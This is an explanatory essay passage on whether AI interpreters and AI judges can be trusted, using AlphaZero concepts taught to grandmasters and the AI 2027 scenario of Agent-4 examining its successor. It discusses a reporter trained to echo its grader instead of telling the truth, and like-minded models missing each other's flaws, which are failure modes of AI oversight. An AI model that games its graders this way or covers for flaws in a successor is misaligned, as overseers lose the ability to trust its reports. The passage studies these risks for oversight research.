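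The grandmasters also learned to find moves, which is different from being able to state the concept. The researchers described the concept themselves but warned that their descriptions might be incomplete. Newsroom America reports that it is hard to evaluate how fully the players understood it. A person who learned a concept from an interpreter in this way might recognise it in new networks but be unable to explain why it mattered.

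Teaching also depends on the teacher being right. AlphaZero's moves worked well as the correct answers because decades of games have shown that programs like it beat people. An AI interpreter has no such record of being right about the aims of models that nobody else understands. If more than 98% of its concepts failed similar tests, people would learn only a small and unusually teachable fraction of them.

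### When an AI judges its own successor

A superhuman AI that examines its successor for its own purposes doesn't have to explain its findings to anyone or persuade them. This is true of Agent-4 when it designs Agent-5 in the scenario *AI 2027*. But its findings still have to be correct, and it would have the same trouble checking them that people have now. If Agent-4 trained a reporter to answer questions about Agent-5, it could grade only the answers it was able to check. A reporter that predicted Agent-4's own conclusions would then score at least as well as a truthful one.

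An AI would have some advantages over people in checking its successor. The gap between two successive models may be much smaller than the gap between people and either model, and more capable judges do better at judging debates. An AI that had designed its successor, or recorded its training, would also know things about it that aren't apparent from the finished weights.

However, the two models would probably have learned from similar data by similar methods. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* warns that language models used as judges tend to favour models like themselves, and that this bias could grow as their mistakes become more alike. An AI might therefore fail to recognise a flaw in its successor. Errors could also build up over generations. If each AI has a 95% chance of judging the next one correctly, the chance that ten successive judgements are all correct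 is about 60%. An AI that was wrongly approved would also go on to judge the next one.

People outside this chain would have even less evidence. They could check the first AI to some extent, but would then have to rely on each model's assessment of the next. With a proof, however, people and every AI in the chain could run the same verifier and get the same answer. But to build a proof about a model's aims, someone would first have to define exactly what it should prove.
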